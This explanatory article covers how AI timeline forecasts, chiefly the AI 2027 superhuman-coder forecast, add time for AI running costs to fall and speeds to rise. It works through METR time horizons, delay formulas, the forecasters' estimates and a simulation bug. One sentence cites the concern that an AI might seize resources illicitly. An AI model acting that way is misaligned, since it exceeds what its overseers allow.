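# Cost and speed adjustments in AI timeline forecasts: from a first capable AI coder to one cheap and fast enough to replace people

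## Why does a forecast of AI capability need an adjustment for cost and speed?

AI timeline forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Many concern software engineering, because a system that could write an AI company's code might speed up the building of its successors. Forecasters usually start with a first-pass forecast, which estimates when some system will be able to do the work at all, regardless of how much it costs to run or how fast it works. But a system that does an engineer's job for ten times an engineer's pay will not replace many engineers. Some forecasters therefore add time for the price to fall and the speed to rise. This extra time is the cost and speed adjustment. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) added an adjustment of several months to their estimate for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress whose coding milestone requires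 large numbers of very fast agents.

### From a trend to a date

One capability measure that forecasters extrapolate is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed it at METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models. They assembled 170 software and research tasks, the shortest taking a person a second and the longest 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and AI agents (language models with access to tools such as a command line) attempted each about eight times. For every agent the researchers then fitted a curve:

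p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/β), and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter.

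A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be reliable on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

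Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, and they put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. If the milestone is a working month, which is 167 hours, the horizon has to grow to about 91 times o3's. That is 6.5 doublings, which would take 3.7 years at 207 days each and end in late 2028. The paper's central estimate was somewhat later, mid-2029, because o3 lay above the long-run trend. METR (2026) put the error bars on a model's horizon at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. A factor of two is one doubling, so on this trend it moves the date by about seven months.

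That calculation does not include cost. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR warns readers not to mistake it for the time an AI spends working. (Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.) As Ord explains in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, METR's evaluators let an agent run until more computing stops helping, because they want the best performance a model can reach. Ord compares the result to Formula 1 racing, which shows what engineers can build but gives little indication of what anyone could afford to drive. To account for this, Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast credits an AI with a given horizon only if it finishes the tasks at least as quickly and cheaply as a human. They judged that this condition left METR's existing figures unchanged, since METR had spent less on its agents than the equivalent human labour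 would cost.

### Any price, human price, abundance

The question predates the time horizon. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, complained that people used "human-level AI" both for a machine that reproduces human thinking at any cost and for one that does so for what a human costs. The first could plausibly come years earlier and should arguably matter much less to the economy, yet people often pictured the two as a single event.

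Whether capability at any cost or capability at human cost matters depends on the question. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, argued that capability at any cost matters for how the public will react, or for whether an AI might seize resources illicitly. For the replacement of workers or very fast economic growth, the relevant threshold is cost parity, the point at which AI completes a task to the same standard for no more than a human would be paid for it. Lifland and Jurkovic used a test of this kind for one of their benchmarks, allowing the AI no more compute than the human's wages for the same task would buy. Some milestones already include a cost condition. The large surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts describes define "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a forecaster who adds a delay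 for reaching cost parity to a survey date would count that delay twice.

Parity on one task is still weak evidence of how many tasks AI can take on. Abundance is a further stage, in which AI labour is so cheap and fast that a company can have far more of it than it ever had of human labour. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains why abundance need not arrive with the capability. The chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies of it at once, millions according to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. But if developers reach a capability by using 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

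A task from METR's suite shows how far apart the three thresholds can be. An engineer must speed up a Python program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip, which METR rates as an eight-hour task. At $120 an hour, the human rate that Ord reads off a METR chart, the work costs $960. Suppose the first AI able to do it costs $28,800 to run on the task, and that this price then falls tenfold each year. The price is $2,880 after one year and $288 after two, so it falls below the engineer's $960 about halfway through the second year. If abundance means a thirtieth of the human price, or $32, the AI reaches it around the end of the third year. A first-pass forecast could be right about the first of these dates and still mislead a reader who wanted to know about jobs.

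All three could also fall on the same day. If the first system to manage the task does it for $20 in 15 minutes, there is no delay to add. Lifland and Jurkovic describe both possibilities. Jurkovic's best guess was that the first systems with the skills of a superhuman coder would be prohibitively expensive, and would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before an hour of their work cost less than an engineer's. But Jurkovic also thought it plausible that developers would never let running costs rise far above the cost of human engineers, in which case the first such system would already be cheap.

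The cost of running a more capable AI depends largely on how developers obtain the new capability. If they get it from better training, the running cost may hardly change. If they get it by letting the model work longer on each problem, Ord estimates that every tenfold increase in that work may raise the cost of use by up to tenfold, so there could perhaps be a period when human-level systems exist but cost more than people. AI Impacts observed that few computer applications at the time cost over ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested a short wait before human-level AI cost no more than a human. It did not rely on this because an early system might be much slower than a human as well as more expensive.

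### What a task costs and how long it takes

Running a trained model, as opposed to training it, uses inference compute. Customers mostly pay for it by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these per-token charges as a way of accounting for the computing used. To a first approximation, then:

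cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

The bill can fall because tokens get cheaper or because a better model needs fewer of them. Providers also charge different prices for different kinds of token, which matters a good deal for coding agents. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model reads the history of the job so far, writes a little, and calls a tool such as a file editor or a test program. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two commercial coding agents. At the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens of stored history, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. A developer's request cost $1.01 on average at list prices. Re-reading costs about a tenth as much per token as fresh input, but there was so much of it that it made up 59.5% of the estimated bill. Everything the models wrote made up 11.2%,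 so a forecaster who counted only the price of an agent's output would miss most of the cost.

Duration has a similar formula, with one more term:

duration of a task = tokens written ÷ tokens per second + time spent waiting on tools

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (Ismayilov, 2026) adds the pause before the first token appears, which an agent incurs at every step. Zhu and colleagues estimate this pause at 3.1 seconds for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then writes at a median of 61.3 tokens per second. A step of 214 tokens therefore takes about 6.6 seconds, and doubling the writing speed would cut that only to about 4.8 seconds.

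Time spent waiting on tools is a harder limit. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that running tools took between 54% and 73% of the elapsed time for every model tested. At those shares, a model that produced its tokens instantly would finish the same work only 1.4 to 1.9 times sooner. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that the model took 40–45% of the time in its tests, and much of the rest went to starting up the agent and its software environment. If a forecast requires a 30-fold gain in speed, faster token generation alone cannot provide it under either split. Agents would also have to take fewer steps, or the tools would have to run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge delays such as compiling code but expect that developers can probably work around them. METR's work gives this some support, since it found that agents already finish sooner than people in large part because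 they take fewer actions.

Price and speed are also linked, since a provider can serve the same model faster at a higher price per token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) sets out to calculate this trade-off.

### The delay formula

Let the gap G be the present cost of a task divided by the cost that the milestone demands, and let r be the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost has fallen by r multiplied by itself t times, or r^t. The milestone arrives when that fall equals the gap, so r^t = G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

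delay in years = ln(G) / ln(r)

If the gap G is 30-fold and shrinks by a factor of 10 each year, the delay is ln(30) / ln(10) = 3.40 / 2.30, or about 1.5 years. Lifland and Jurkovic give the same figure for the slow end of one range of estimates. If G is 1 or less, the system already meets the requirement and the delay is zero. The same arithmetic works for speed, with G as the required speed divided by the present speed.

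The time needed to close the gap grows with the logarithm of its size, so an error in the size changes the forecast only modestly. At a rate of 10 times a year, doubling the gap from 30-fold to 60-fold adds less than four months. An error in the rate matters more. At 3 times a year, the 30-fold gap takes 3.1 years to close.

The formula also assumes a steady rate, but rates of change in AI often vary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post, estimates that time horizons are growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. These figures are for capability, not price, but a price trend fitted to a few years of fast decline may also fail to last.

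The adjustment also depends on the starting gap between AI and human costs, but nobody can measure the running cost of a system that does not yet exist. The human cost is uncertain too. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. At equal hourly pay, an AI that matched the contractors on cost would therefore cost 5 to 18 times as much as the maintainers. If AI costs fell by a factor of 10 each year, closing that gap would take 0.7 to 1.3 years.

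The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on the rate of improvement, so Lifland and Jurkovic use it only as an intermediate step in their more detailed model. They express each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, then shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up the research. If AI doubled the pace for the whole period, a yearly factor of 10 would become 100 and the delay of 1.5 years would shrink to about nine months. It is uncertain how much AI will help in time, because companies will use a coding system sparingly while it costs more than the engineers it might replace, so it will help least when the gap is largest.

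## How did the AI 2027 forecast calculate the adjustment?

Lifland and Jurkovic, with forecasters from the company FutureSearch, published the fullest example of a cost and speed adjustment in April 2025. Their forecast accompanied the AI 2027 scenario, in which an AI company automates its coding in early 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning, and that they did not work out the numbers first and then copy them into the story.

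*AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, replaced this forecast and puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later. The old version is still useful for following the calculation, because each forecaster gave and explained a separate figure for cost and speed.

### What counts as a superhuman coder

The forecasters estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder (SC). The company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many SC agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. For example, a company with 1,000 research engineers could run 30,000 agents, and a job that takes its best engineer 30 hours would take an agent one hour.

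The definition covers only the coding in AI research. An SC must be able to implement experiments in any researcher's area of expertise, but people can still decide which experiments to run. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first SC to be at least as good as the median researcher at these decisions, but they did not require it. The speed requirement applies to the whole task, so an agent that finishes in fewer steps does not have to write or think 30 times as fast as a person.

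The 5% is roughly the share of compute that the authors expected AI companies to be spending on automated research by the time they reached SC. The milestone therefore doesn't fix how much compute each agent can use, and a company with twice as much compute per engineer could meet it with agents that each used twice as much. To calculate a delay, Lifland and Jurkovic replaced the 5% with a simpler requirement that the AI do each task 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

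### Adding months to the time-horizon trend

The simpler of their two methods, time-horizon extension, starts from the 15-minute 80% time horizon that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, but they disagreed about how long it had to become. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time, which takes ten doublings to reach, or 45 months at a steady pace. Lifland's was ten years, which takes just over 16 doublings, or 73 months. Both also gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which would shorten the totals to about 29 and 37 months.

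An AI with the required horizon might still be too slow or too expensive to be an SC. To account for this, the forecasters added a median of 4 months and gave an 80% chance that the true figure was between 0.5 and 30 months. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* includes plots of the simulation in which this step appears as a flat stretch at the end of each curve, because the horizon has reached its target and only cost and speed are still improving.

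For the forecast's second method, Lifland estimated that going from human cost and speed to the 30-fold requirement would take 6.9 months. But on his and Jurkovic's reading of METR's data, METR's agents already cost five to ten times less than people on average and worked about five times as fast. The forecasters therefore cut the estimate by about half, to 4 months.

The delay formula supports a cut of roughly this size. A fivefold head start reduces a 30-fold gap to a sixfold one. Since ln(6) / ln(30) is 0.53, closing the smaller gap takes 53% as long as closing the full one, or 3.6 months. A tenfold head start leaves a threefold gap, which takes 2.2 months to close. The published estimate of 4 months is therefore slightly high if the head start lasts. However, METR measured the head start on tasks that take people at most 30 hours, and an AI that can do months of work may not be so cheap.

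### One gap in a sequence

Lifland put more weight on the second method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, such as writing scripts to train a model. The forecasters estimated when an AI would score 1.5 on it, which they took to be about what the best human could average with eight hours per task. They then listed the milestones that would still separate that AI from an SC. Each is harder than the one before, so an AI has to pass them in order. They estimated the months between milestones and added them up.

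Lifland and Jurkovic give these medians, in months:

| Gap | What the AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change code across files with over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
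| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run as 30 times more agents than engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The 80% intervals for the cost and speed adjustment were 1 to 48 months for Lifland, 1 to 36 for Jurkovic and 4.5 to 36 for FutureSearch.

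The time-horizon milestone already requires the AI to match humans on cost and speed, and every later milestone keeps that condition. The cost and speed step therefore starts at parity and takes the full 6.9 months, without the head start that METR's agents provided in the simpler method.

The forecast may undercount the time AI takes to become as cheap as a human engineer. Suppose the first AI that can do month-long projects costs ten times as much as an engineer. The time its price takes to fall to the engineer's level belongs to the earlier steps, but the forecasters estimated those steps mainly from other things, such as the size of codebases and how much agents' scores drop without feedback. Jurkovic did expect the first capable systems to be far too expensive, but gave this as a reason for the length of the cost and speed step, which by definition starts only once AI costs no more than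 an engineer.

### Where the three estimates came from

Lifland started from a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. He expected the cost of agents' work to fall faster because Epoch's figures left out savings from using fewer tokens, and its trends began at prices already below human cost, where he thought declines would be slower. RE-Bench was a closer comparison because agents there had started near human cost. Between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cost of a given score on RE-Bench had dropped about tenfold in four months, equivalent to 1,000-fold a year. Lifland discounted this figure because later data suggested that the jump between those versions was unusually large.

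He settled on token prices falling by a factor of 10 to 10,000 a year. At those rates, a 30-fold fall takes between a little over a third of a year and 1.5 years. Cheaper tokens do not always arrive faster, so he widened the range to 0.2 to 3 years, and then to 0.1 to 4 years "for good measure". Rounded to whole months, that is the interval of 1 to 48 months.

The median follows from those two bounds. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled the gap as a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal bell curve. A bell curve is symmetric, so its median lies halfway between its 10th and 90th percentiles, which are the ends of an 80% interval. If the ends of the interval are a and b, then

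ln(median) = (ln a + ln b) / 2

median = √(a × b)

This is the geometric mean of the bounds. For bounds of 1 and 48 months, it is √48, or about 6.9 months. Jurkovic's bounds of 1 and 36 give exactly 6. FutureSearch's bounds of 4.5 and 36 give 12.7. The published figure is slightly higher, at 13.5, perhaps because it combines the views of two forecasters.

With this method, widening a range to express more doubt can also move the median. Lifland's range of 0.2 to 3 years has a median of 9.3 months. He widened it and rounded the ends, which lowered the median by more than two months, although he had no new evidence for a shorter wait.

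Jurkovic broadly agreed with Lifland and also compared the costs of particular models. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. About a year and a half later, GPT-4o mini cost $0.60 and had similar benchmark results. Half a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 roughly matched it at about a third of the cost, after allowing for the extra tokens R1 used. Jurkovic took both comparisons to show that costs fell about tenfold a year, though the GPT-4 prices imply a more than twentyfold annual drop.

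If costs fell 10-fold a year, the wait would be 18 months, three times Jurkovic's median. A six-month wait would require costs to fall 900-fold a year. Jurkovic had some reasons to go below 18 months. The first capable systems might be cheap from the start. Also, OpenAI's o3-mini had cut the cost of a given result on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, by about a hundredfold, which might mean that prices had begun to fall faster. But Jurkovic doubted that ARC-AGI measures the relevant abilities, so the six-month estimate rests largely on judgment.

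FutureSearch considered several cases:

- If speed improves along with cost, only the 30-fold fall in cost remains. At Epoch's median rate of 50 times a year, this takes about 10.5 months.
- If AI starts at human cost and human speed, and has to improve 30-fold on each separately, the combined gap is 900-fold. At 10 times a year, this takes about three years.
- If AI starts near human cost but already works five times as fast, it needs another sixfold gain in speed and a 30-fold fall in cost, or 180-fold together. FutureSearch put this at about 29 months at 10 times a year.

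The delay formula gives a time two months shorter for the 180-fold case, at ln(180) / ln(10) = 2.26 years, or 27 months. That difference is small compared with an interval of 4.5 to 36 months. FutureSearch considered the 900-fold case too conservative, and its median of 13.5 months is much closer to the 10.5-month case than to either of the others.

Schwarz, who worked on the forecast for FutureSearch, later explained that its figure was about seven months longer than those of Lifland and Jurkovic because FutureSearch did not expect the fastest declines in token costs to continue. It thought costs would fall by a factor of about 10 a year instead of 50. Its median of 13.5 months is still shorter than the 18 months this rate implies, which allows for faster progress or a head start.

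According to a note added to the forecast in December 2025, Lifland should have reasoned about speed and the number of copies instead of speed and cost. Doing so would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years (about 8 or 23 months), depending on the data. Both figures are longer than his original 6.9 months, and FutureSearch's 13.5 months falls between them.

### How much of the total wait is due to cost and speed

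The cost and speed step makes up 16% of the sum of Lifland's medians, 18% of Jurkovic's and 18% of FutureSearch's. The shares are similar even though FutureSearch's estimate for the step is about twice as long, because FutureSearch also expected most of the other steps to take longer. Cost and speed is the smallest of the four areas of disagreement Schwarz lists. The largest is feedback loops, where FutureSearch expected the AI to need about 14 months more than the other forecasters did.

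These shares are only a rough guide, because the median of a total is generally not the sum of the medians of its parts. For example, if two independent gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 7 or 48 months, each has a median of 7 months, and the medians sum to 14. But the median of the total is 49 months, because at least one gap takes 48 months in five of the nine possible combinations. Lognormal gaps show a similar but less extreme effect, because a few very long waits pull the total up. Lifland's interval of 1 to 48 months implies a mean of about 22 months, three times the median.

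Lifland and Jurkovic reduced this effect by giving the gaps a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one capability proves difficult, the others probably will too. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, the median of their total would equal the sum of their medians. The cost and speed gap also matters more than its median suggests because its distribution has a long tail. Lifland's upper bound for it is higher than for any other gap except the time horizon.

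### From months of progress to calendar months

The months in the table are months of progress at the 2024 rate, which pass more quickly if AI speeds up research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI assistance would speed up the algorithmic half. If algorithmic progress runs m times as fast as in 2024 and compute keeps growing as before, then

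overall pace = (m + 1) / 2

Lifland's median for m at the arrival of SC was 8.5, and Jurkovic's was 5.5. With m at 8.5, the overall pace is 4.75, and 6.9 months of 2024 progress would take about a month and a half. But m reaches its full value only when SC arrives. It is between about 1.05 and 1.6 when an AI first reaches the target score on RE-Bench, and it climbs as the AI crosses the gaps. With Lifland's medians and the steps in the order of the table, m should rise from about 3.5 to 5.6 during the cost and speed step, so the 6.9 months of progress would take about two and a half calendar months.

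The published simulation calculated this climb incorrectly. Lifland had meant the speed-up, m − 1, to grow exponentially. If m rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the speed-up rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, it should equal the geometric mean of those values, 0.87, which makes m 1.87. The code instead took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. As a result, AI progress at the simulation's halfway point ran at twice its 2024 pace instead of the 1.4 times Lifland had intended.

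The critic titotal, a physicist, exposed this bug by running the calculation backwards. For earlier years it produced values of m below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed research down. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the bug in its December 2025 reply and found that correcting it alone moved the median arrival of SC about nine months later. The bug had shortened the whole wait for SC, including the cost and speed step, and it shifted the date by more than Lifland's entire median estimate for that step.

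### Whether the step deserved a number at all

Titotal also argued that the forecast's model as a whole had too many parts for the few data points behind it, and that people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or evidence. The cost and speed step is open to this criticism because Lifland and Jurkovic both set their final figures by judgment.

The AI Futures Project replied that people have to make choices that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that without a model they would have only intuition. If its forecasters left out a factor that seemed important, they would still adjust for it in their heads, so they thought it more transparent to write the number down. They accepted that the model somewhat understated the uncertainty, and added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

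Including an explicit estimate for cost and speed is reasonable, because leaving the step out would have meant assuming that the first capable system was already fast and cheap enough. A reader who expects costs to fall tenfold a year can also replace the 6.9 months with 18. But the estimate is still a guess, and a reader who saw only the final date would not know how much of it was guesswork.

After the AI Futures Project addressed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, Lifland's median under time-horizon extension moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland's May 2025 update lists seven changes, none of them to the cost and speed estimate. The largest change better accounted for diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance in software takes more research than the last.

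The AI Futures Project gives four main reasons for the later dates in its replacement model: AI contributes less to research before SC, compute and staff grow more slowly, experiments need computing power, and the assumptions about time horizons have changed. Cost and speed are not among these reasons either. The new model has no separate cost and speed gap, and its main coding milestone, the Automated Coder, does not require the 30-fold advantages of an SC.

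## How do speed, cost and the number of copies trade against one another?

The definition of a superhuman coder requires 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic calculated the delay using a simpler requirement, that each task take a thirtieth of the time and money. An agent can meet the simpler requirement and still fall well short of the definition, by an amount that depends on which part of the technology has improved.

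### Fewer tokens, faster tokens, cheaper tokens

Suppose an agent needs T tokens for a task and produces s tokens per second at a price of p per token. The task then costs T × p and, leaving out time spent waiting on tools, takes T / s seconds. The number of copies depends on what an agent costs to run for a second:

cost of running one agent for a second = s × p

copies a budget can run at once = budget per second / (s × p)

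A tenfold improvement in each of the three quantities has these effects:

| Tenfold improvement | Time per task | Cost per task | Copies on a fixed budget | Tasks finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens per task | One tenth | One tenth | Unchanged | Ten times as many |
| More tokens per second, at the same price per token | One tenth | Unchanged | One tenth | Unchanged |
| Lower price per token | Unchanged | One tenth | Ten times as many | Ten times as many |

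On a fixed budget, generating tokens faster reduces the number of copies that can run, because each agent spends money on tokens more quickly. Only a lower price per token lets the same budget run more agents at once.

Suppose a company with 1,000 engineers can afford to run 1,000 agents, each as fast as an engineer and costing $100 an hour. A 30-hour job costs $3,000. If the agents then need only a thirtieth of the tokens, the job takes one hour and costs $100, making it 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper. But each agent still costs $100 an hour, so the company can still run only 1,000 of them. It could afford to run 30,000 at the new speed if the hourly cost fell to $3.33. The job would then cost $3.33, which is 900 times less than at the start.

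### The cost-per-second argument

Lifland's original estimate included a check that cutting cost 30-fold would also raise speed 30-fold. If an agent's cost per second stays the same, a task that costs a thirtieth as much must also take a thirtieth of the time. If the cost per second doubles, the task must take a sixtieth of the time to reach the same total cost. That beats the speed target, so Lifland would have shortened his estimate. If the cost per second falls, the agent misses the speed target and the estimate should be longer.

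Lifland's two sources of data showed different trends in cost per second. On RE-Bench, the older and newer versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same token prices and wrote 66 and 58 tokens per second, so the cost per second barely changed. In Epoch's data on token prices, the cost per token fell 30-fold while speed only doubled, so the cost per second fell about 15-fold. He expected the path to a cheap superhuman coder to look more like RE-Bench, and he lengthened his range only a little.

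The reasoning works for speed and cost per task, but it leaves out the number of copies. When the cost per second stays the same, the company gets no extra agents, so the case that Lifland treated as exactly meeting the target is short of agents by a factor of 30. If the cost per second rises, which he counted as favorable, the shortage gets worse. Lifland acknowledged this mistake in a December 2025 note, adding that he should have tracked token efficiency, tokens per second and price per token separately.

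### How 30 and 30 become 27,000

To combine speed and copies, Lifland converted both into parallel labour: the number of workers at ordinary speed who would advance a project at the same pace. Adding people to a project usually brings diminishing returns, since they have to divide the work, wait for one another and fit the pieces together. The AI Futures Model assumes by default that the pace of coding rises with the square root of the number of workers, so four times as many people finish twice as fast. Doubling everyone's speed also finishes the work twice as fast. On this rule a twofold gain in speed is worth four times the workers, and in general

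parallel labour = copies × speed²

For a superhuman coder this gives 30 × 30² = 27,000.

In the RE-Bench case, agents came to need a tenth of the tokens in four months. That makes them 10 times as fast and adds no copies, so parallel labour grows by 10², or 100 times, every four months. There are three such periods in a year:

delay = ln(27,000) / ln(100³) = 10.20 / 13.82 = 0.74 years

In the Epoch case, the price per token falls 30-fold in nine months while tokens per second double. The lower price would allow 30 times as many copies, but each agent now uses tokens twice as fast, which leaves 15 times as many. The gain in speed is worth 2², or 4, so parallel labour grows 60-fold every nine months:

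delay = ln(27,000) / ln(60^(12/9)) = 10.20 / 5.46 = 1.87 years

These delays are just under 9 months and about 22 months, compared with the original 6.9.

The shorter figure is probably too short, because the correction uses the RE-Bench jump in full, whereas Lifland had originally discounted it as unusually large. If agents had become only five times as efficient in those four months, the delay would be almost 13 months. The Epoch figure also assumes a fast decline of 30-fold in nine months, or about 93-fold a year. At the 50-fold median Lifland started from, the delay would be about 2.2 years.

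Both calculations start with one agent per engineer, working at an engineer's speed, and hold the budget fixed. The times would be considerably shorter if agents already worked five times as fast at the same cost per second. The remaining gap would then be 27,000 / 25, or 1,080, which would take about 6 months to close in the RE-Bench case and 15 in the Epoch case.

### Changing the exponent

The exponent of 2 comes from the square-root rule. If the pace of work rises with the number of workers to the power λ, a k-fold speed-up is worth having k^(1/λ) times as many workers. With no diminishing returns, λ and the exponent are both 1. An exponent of 1.5 corresponds to a λ of two thirds.

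| Exponent on speed | Parallel labour required | RE-Bench case | Epoch case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.98 years | 1.50 years |
| 1.5 | 4,930 | 0.82 years | 1.70 years |
| 2 | 27,000 | 0.74 years | 1.87 years |

As the exponent rises, the RE-Bench delay gets shorter and the Epoch delay gets longer. A higher exponent raises the requirement but also gives more weight to gains in speed. All the improvement in the RE-Bench case is in speed, while most of the improvement in the Epoch case is in copies. Across this range, the choice of exponent changes either delay by no more than about four and a half months. The choice between RE-Bench and Epoch matters more at every exponent.

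The exponent may not be constant, however. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to models in which doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because each improvement has to be found, made and tested before work on the next can begin. Beyond some number, extra workers mostly repeat one another's work. If so, matching a given speedup takes a larger proportional increase in copies when there are already many, and the hundreds of agents per engineer in the Epoch case would contribute less than the formula implies.

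Trammell also gives reasons why AI agents might share work better than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and exchange code and experiment logs without a training period. But copies of one model also tend to share biases, so a thousand of them may try the same few ideas. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem and measuring where the gains stop. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question.

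A company can also reach 27,000 without having a superhuman coder as defined. After 0.74 years in the RE-Bench case, it has one agent per engineer, working 164 times as fast as the engineer. After 1.87 years in the Epoch case, it has about 850 agents per engineer, each only 5.6 times as fast. To reach 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast, the company would have to trade speed for copies in the first case and copies for speed in the second. At an unchanged price per token, slowing the 164-fold agents to 30 times human speed would pay for only 5.5 agents per engineer. The row for an exponent of 1 is a better guide to the literal definition, because 30 times as many agents working 30 times as fast finish 900 times as many tasks. Even that row assumes that the company can trade copies for speed freely, but hardware limits this.

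### Serving many users or serving one user quickly

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory. One reading can serve many requests, so providers process requests together in batches. For a model on a single chip, *Inference economics of language models* gives

time per token = the longer of (time to read the weights) and (batch size × arithmetic time per request)

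chip time per token = time per token / batch size

As long as reading the model's weights takes longer than the arithmetic, adding a request to the batch lowers the cost per token without slowing the other requests. Based on the specifications of Nvidia's H100 chip, with weights stored as 16-bit numbers, the two times are equal at a batch of about 300 requests. Beyond that, each added request slows the whole batch and no longer lowers the cost per token.

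Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through a larger example, in which a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips serves the open model Kimi K2.6. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. With B users, the rack needs about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds to finish a batch, or 1.5B milliseconds once B passes roughly 870. These formulas imply:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
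|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 767 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 383 | 667,000 |

Going from 100 users to 870 raises total token output sixfold and cuts each user's speed by about 30%. Doubling the number of users from there adds no tokens and halves everyone's speed. Real systems are slower than this idealised calculation predicts. When Epoch AI fitted its model to benchmark runs, it found a fixed overhead of 5 milliseconds per step, which limits a user to 200 steps per second even when no one else is using the rack.

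Coding agents benefit less from batching than this example suggests, because they have long histories that the chip must also read or process. With 25,000 tokens of input, total output stops rising at about 130 users instead of 870. Zhu and colleagues' median coding step had a history of 119,000 tokens.

A provider can increase speed by splitting the model across more chips, so that each one reads a smaller part of it. But the chips then have to combine their results several times in each of the model's layers, and every exchange takes time, however little data it carries. *Inference economics of language models* notes that without these delays, speed could in principle quadruple for each doubling of the cost per token. The delays impose a maximum speed that more spending can't raise. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the paper estimates a maximum of 122 tokens per second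 on H100 chips, compared with 61 at the setting it predicts providers will choose. Across the five models it examines, the maximum is between 1.6 and 2 times the speed at the predicted setting.

Better chips and software can raise the maximum speed. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, can double the speed at the same cost per token. The figures above already include this gain. The paper estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips, up to the H100, brought about 25% more tokens per second at a fixed cost per token. At that rate, a 30-fold gain would take about 15 generations. Larger models run more slowly, with speed falling roughly with the square root of model size, so a model with four times as many weights runs at about half the speed.

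### What providers charge for speed

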